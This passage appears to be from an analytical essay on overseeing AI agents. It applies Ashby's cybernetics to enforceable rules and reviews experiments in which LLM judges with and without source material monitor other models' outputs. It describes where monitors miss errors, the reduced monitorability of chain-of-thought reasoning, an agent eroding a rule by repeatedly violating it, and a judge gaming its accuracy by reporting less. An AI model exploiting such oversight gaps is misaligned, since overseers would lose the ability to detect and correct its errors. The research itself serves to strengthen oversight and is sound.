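An overseer with only two responses may still need a large model to choose between them. For an agent with 1,024 known behaviours, a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries is enough. But an agent that takes 40 steps, with four options at each, has 2⁸⁰ possible behaviours, or about 10²⁴. Nobody can write out a table that long, so the overseer needs a rule that computes each yes-or-no answer.

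Some rules, such as "never delete a file", are easy to compute because the overseer can check each step in isolation. To judge in advance whether an action breaks a rule such as "no action may take the inlet air above 27 °C in the next six hours", the overseer must predict how the action will affect the temperature, which requires something like a world model of the hall. If the air warms slowly enough and the first mistake would not be fatal, the overseer can instead let the agent act, watch the thermometer and step in when the temperature rises.

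Telukunta and colleagues take Conant and Ashby's theorem to mean that supervisors should use models of agents' intentions, limits and deviations. The theorem does not imply this, though it may be good advice. A perfect overseer only has to sort situations by the response they need, and a short table could do that. Janssen is more cautious and cites the theorem only for overseers that can affect what happens next. The theorem does not apply to an auditor who reviews an agent's actions a year later and changes nothing, because that auditor is not a regulator.

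### Rules that an overseer can enforce

Janssen also treats the law of requisite variety as a qualitative guide, not a proof about oversight. Janssen argues that an annual audit cannot be the only form of oversight, because an agent keeps choosing new actions between audits.

The paper's more useful contribution is a condition on when an overseer can regulate compliance with a legal rule. The rule must be measurable, some channel must sense the relevant facts, a decision procedure must use them, and an intervention must follow. For example, to enforce a rule that an agent may not send customers' personal data outside the company, someone has to define which data count as personal. The record must show whether a message contains such data and whether its recipient is outside the company. The overseer then needs a procedure that detects when both are true and the power to block the message.

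Many logs would fail at the second step. A log that lists the time of each message and shows that the agent had permission to send it contains neither of the necessary facts. Making the log tamper-proof or adding more entries of the same kind would not supply them.

Janssen states this as a criterion for yes-or-no questions about particular events. A record can answer such a question only if it contains the legal category of the events and the relation between them that determines the answer. For example, to find out whether an agent had valid authority to make a payment, an overseer must know who granted the authority, what it covered and whether anyone had withdrawn it before the payment. Meeting the criterion is necessary but not sufficient, since the record might be false or the overseer might read it too late.

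The argument for the criterion is sound but nearly a truism, because no one can get an answer from a record that omits a fact the answer depends on. The practical question is how often real logs omit such facts. Janssen plans to test this by giving three panels of experts the same cases with different records: a plain log, a log that also shows where information came from, and one that adds the legal categories. The paper reports no results yet. The criterion also does not cover properties such as fairness, which depend on a pattern across many decisions.

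A sensing channel can also narrow as AI systems change. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning that an overseer can learn less from the reasoning a model writes out.

### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much worse an overseer performs when its sensing channel leaves out relevant facts. The overseers were language models acting as judges, which reported errors in another model's output. Each judge worked under two conditions with the same instructions. The blind judge saw only the output, while the informed judge also saw the material the output had to respect, such as a source document.

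In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI system found three passages and wrongly answered that they did not contain enough information to determine the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The informed judge found the error, but the blind judge missed it in all three of its checks. The answer looked sensibly cautious, and nothing in it could have revealed the mistake.

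The clearest measurement comes from Kumar and colleagues, who tested three judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a dataset in which people had labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a document. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it passes, on which guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much to run as the cheapest, but scored only 0.012 higher without the documents.

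A better judge helped once it could see the source. Kumar and colleagues tested judges on RAGTruth, a collection of AI-written answers in which people had marked the errors. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged errors that were real. The three judges scored between 0.19 and 0.22 without the source; with it, the cheapest scored 0.34 and the most expensive 0.48. Access to the source and the ability to use it therefore seem to complement each other.

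The amount of computation needed also depended on the task, even when the verdict was only "error" or "no error". Kumar and colleagues built a checker around a small model that only tests whether one statement follows from another. On 390 RAGTruth answers, it found 93% of the errors, about as many as the informed language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it was unreliable on summaries, which paraphrase their sources, flagging 96% of the bad ones and 92% of the good ones.

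### How much of the source the judge needs

In a separate test, one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 166 of the RAGTruth answers. With the whole source, it found 92.7% of the errors. Kumar and colleagues then showed it only the three source sentences nearest each claim, which together made up 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the errors, or 98% as many as before. They conclude that about a tenth of the source is enough to find almost all of the errors found with the whole source.

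Another result from the same test weakens this conclusion. When Kumar and colleagues removed the relevant sentences and showed the judge the remaining 89% of the source, it still found 87.0% of the errors. The share of errors found therefore depended little on which part of the source the judge saw. The relevant sentences mainly prevented false complaints, which nearly tripled without them. With only the relevant sentences, the judge made 3.73 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 3.36 for the full source, so the test missed the target they had set in advance. Another language model matched the complaints to the marked errors, and no person checked its decisions.

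Selecting the sentences also takes work, because a program has to compare each claim with the whole source to find the nearest ones. The judge then reads less of the source, but the oversight system still needs access to all of it.

Extra material can also make a judge worse. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source that belonged to a different question, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. On news summaries, adding a good human-written summary as a reference alongside the original article lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. Many different summaries of an article can be correct, and the judge seems to have treated sentences missing from the human summary as errors. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer, where that answer is the only member of the goal set.

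Kumar and colleagues call a judge that sees only the output an error-controlled regulator, but the label fits poorly because this blind judge often cannot detect the error. The informed judge is closer to error control because it compares a finished answer with the requirements it should have met.

### When an AI system acts on the reports

A judge's mistakes matter more when a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues' largest experiment of this kind used 1,080 responses that two small language models had written to instructions with precise constraints, such as a maximum length or a required keyword. There were 1,664 constraints in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each response, the model that wrote it revised it, and a program counted how many constraints the new version met. In this experiment, the blind judge saw the response but not the instruction.

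The table shows the results after one revision, together with smaller experiments on 300 questions and 300 arithmetic problems.

| | Constraints met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| No report, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
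| Checking program's report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The blind judge's reports did more harm than telling the model to revise without saying what was wrong. Revisions based on the reports fixed 90 constraints and broke 331, while revisions based on the bare instruction fixed 98 and broke 56. Of the 331 broken constraints, the judge had wrongly reported 185 as failures. The other 146 broke as side effects of other edits. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, 71% and 68% over three rounds of revision.

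A judge that can see none of the instruction is an unusually bad overseer. In a later, exploratory run, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge the user's request but hid the constraints, as might happen when a company puts its rules in a separate system prompt. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 percentage points. The advantage of simply telling the model to revise is less general. On arithmetic, this instruction was the worst option in the table, probably because the model had nothing new to check and changed answers that were already right.

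These experiments also show why the variety of an overseer's reports is a poor measure of its quality. Variety doesn't measure whether the reports depend on the errors or identify them correctly. The blind judge could produce an enormous range of complaints, but many of them had little to do with the actual errors. In one comparison on the 300-response subset, the checking program's lists of failures had the least variety of the error lists but led to the largest gain, 7.4 points. Free-text reports from the informed judge gained 5.9 points, the same as the bare instruction. A score from 1 to 5 gained only 3.6 points, although it could carry up to 2.3 bits.

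Two judges with the same information could also produce very different results. When Kumar and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5 in another exploratory run, the informed judge's reports raised the share of correct answers by 15.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for Gemini. Both judges did harm when blind. An overseer's information therefore limits how well it can do, but something inside the overseer determines how close it comes to that limit.

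The experiments vary the information shown to a judge but do not measure its internal model, so they don't identify how much an overseer must model. A company, Hosho, did the work and released it as a preprint. Before the experiments, Kumar and colleagues recorded 83 testable clauses in a private repository. They tested 81, of which 32 met their stated bar and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions from cybernetic theory failed, and they say that their findings rest on the measurements, not on Ashby's framework. The large gap between blind and informed judges is among the better-supported results, because on LLM-AggreFact it appeared with all three judges and the scores came from human labels.

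### Norms under revision

In all these experiments, the norm was fixed before the judge started. People are still deciding what to allow many AI agents to do. An overseer used in the meantime may have to track more than the current rule requires.

Suppose ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent contacts an outside server or changes its own settings, describe its 1,024 behaviours. If the current rule forbids only contact with outside servers, the overseer needs to sense 1 bit. Next month, a new rule might forbid changes to settings, and the company might want to know how often the agent had already made them. The overseer is then in the same position as an agent that is given its goal late. It could not answer if it had stored only its old verdicts. Storing all ten features would take 10 bits per behaviour and let it apply any rule about them.

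A later rule might also concern an eleventh feature, such as where the agent got its information. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that norms, beliefs and knowledge can drift without a system's designer noticing, so an overseer that has enough variety now may later need more. This is a reason to keep detailed records of actions and their sources when storage is cheap, even if no current rule refers to them.

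The overseer also has to track the norm. If every rule is a list of forbidden features, there are 2¹⁰ possible rules, and specifying one takes 10 bits. An overseer that hasn't been told the rule could learn it from ten verdicts, by asking about ten behaviours that each have a different single feature. But if a rule can forbid any set of behaviours, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Each verdict then settles only one behaviour, so the overseer might need 1,024 verdicts. Keeping up with changing norms is therefore much easier when people can state them as short rules than when they can only judge individual cases.

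Stating the norm clearly does not guarantee good oversight. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues asked the informed judge whether a response met every constraint instead of whether it was good. The judge wrongly marked 41% of the satisfied constraints as failed, down from 55%, but the revised responses were no better overall.

When a rule changes, the overseer must also know when the change took effect. An agent that used its authority on Monday did nothing wrong if someone withdrew that authority on Tuesday. To judge such cases, the overseer needs a dated record of the rules and permissions as well as a record of the agent's actions.

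During the revision, an overseer may not know which of several draft rules will apply. If stopping is always safe, the overseer can stop every behaviour that any draft forbids. Suppose each draft forbids 16 of the 1,024 behaviours and no two drafts overlap. With two drafts, the overseer stops 32 behaviours, 16 of them needlessly. With ten, it stops 160, 144 of them needlessly. Uncertainty about the rule therefore reduces useful work even if the overseer recognizes every behaviour perfectly.

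This precaution fails when the drafts require incompatible actions. One draft might require an agent to delete customers' records after 30 days, while another requires it to keep them for auditors. Stopping the agent would leave the records in place and violate the first draft. More information about the agent's behaviour would not resolve the conflict, so the overseer has to refer it to someone with the authority to choose between the drafts.

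Wang and colleagues suggest using two loops, modelled on Ashby's homeostat. A fast loop keeps an agent to its current goal, and a slow loop revises the goal when violations persist despite the fast loop's corrections. They warn that mixing the two makes an agent either too rigid or liable to drift. An overseer could divide its work the same way, applying the current rule to each action and collecting evidence for a later review of the rule.

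Persistent violations may mean that the rule is badly drawn or that the agent is behaving badly. If the overseer relaxed its rule whenever violations continued, an agent could change the rule by breaking it often enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a similar danger, in which a group gradually replaces a worthwhile goal with a worse one, such as when researchers who wanted to publish good work begin to aim for as many papers as possible. To tell whether the rule or the agent is at fault, the overseer needs evidence about the results the rule was meant to secure. If a spending limit exists to prevent fraud, for example, the overseer should check whether the purchases above the limit were fraudulent, not just count them.

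Kumar and colleagues likewise conclude that someone other than the judge must decide what counts as an error, because a judge that set its own standard could look more accurate by reporting less. They also propose that an adequate judge should revise its model when the system it oversees changes, and be able to detect when its model has become inadequate. They have not tested whether a judge that is told of a change revises its model. Their early attempts to detect inadequacy measured the gap between what an AI system knew and what a question required, but this measure barely predicted which answers would be right among questions for which the system had all the relevant material.
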